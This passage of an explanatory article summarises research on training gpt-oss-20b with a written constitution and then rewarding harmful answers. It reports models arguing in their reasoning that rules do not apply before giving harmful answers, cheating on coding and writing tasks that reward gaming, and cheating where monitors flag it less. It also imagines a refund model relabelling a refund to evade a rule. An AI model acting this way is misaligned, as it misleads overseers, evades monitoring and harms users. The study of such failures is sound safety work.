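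The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8 per cent of such requests before this training and 82 per cent after 60 steps of it. Models that had learned the constitution reached 60 per cent after 60 steps, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original. The rule against harm may explain little of this delay, because a model whose constitution left it out changed about as slowly.

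The models could still recall their rules. Before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv, a makeshift knife, is "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model was 34 per cent. Khursheed and colleagues then put the constitution back into the prompt, and in other runs they started the model's reasoning with a reminder of it. Neither change brought the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level.

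These models had the text of the rule and reasoned about it, but they still broke it. This is strong evidence that having a rule and reasoning about it don't always make a model follow it. The transplant experiments with the same model showed that reasoning can influence conduct, but here the rewards had also shaped the reasoning the model wrote. The wording of the rule may have made this easier, since "serious harm" leaves room for argument. A rule about refunds over $500 leaves less room, although a model could still decide that a payment doesn't count as a refund.

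Khursheed and colleagues also varied the reasons for the rules. One constitution gave none, another told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived them from American interests. The three resulting models behaved much alike. This seems to conflict with *Teaching Claude Why*, where examples that gave reasons worked far better. But America's lead in AI is an odd reason not to help someone make a weapon, and better reasons might have had more effect. The researchers also trained only one model on each constitution, and Anthropic's experiments didn't reward the model for misbehaving.

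The constitution had a more lasting effect on behaviour that the later training didn't reward. When the researchers rewarded models in coding tasks that could be passed by cheating, the models with a constitution learned to cheat on similar tasks too. But in short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by how many times it used words like "grateful", they still cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training. The later training in other studies, including Schoen's and Anthropic's, did not reward the opposite behaviour, and Khursheed and colleagues suggest that this is why those studies found that the effects of training on principles survive later training.

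The refund company could create such a reward by accident. If it trains its model to close complaints quickly, the model may learn to recall the refund rule and conclude that the $640 is a goodwill payment. Anyone who read the chain of thought could catch that argument, but cheating in code was harder to catch. On realistic software tasks, monitoring models flagged a smaller share of the cheats by models with a constitution than of the cheats by the original model, apparently because the models with a constitution cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot.
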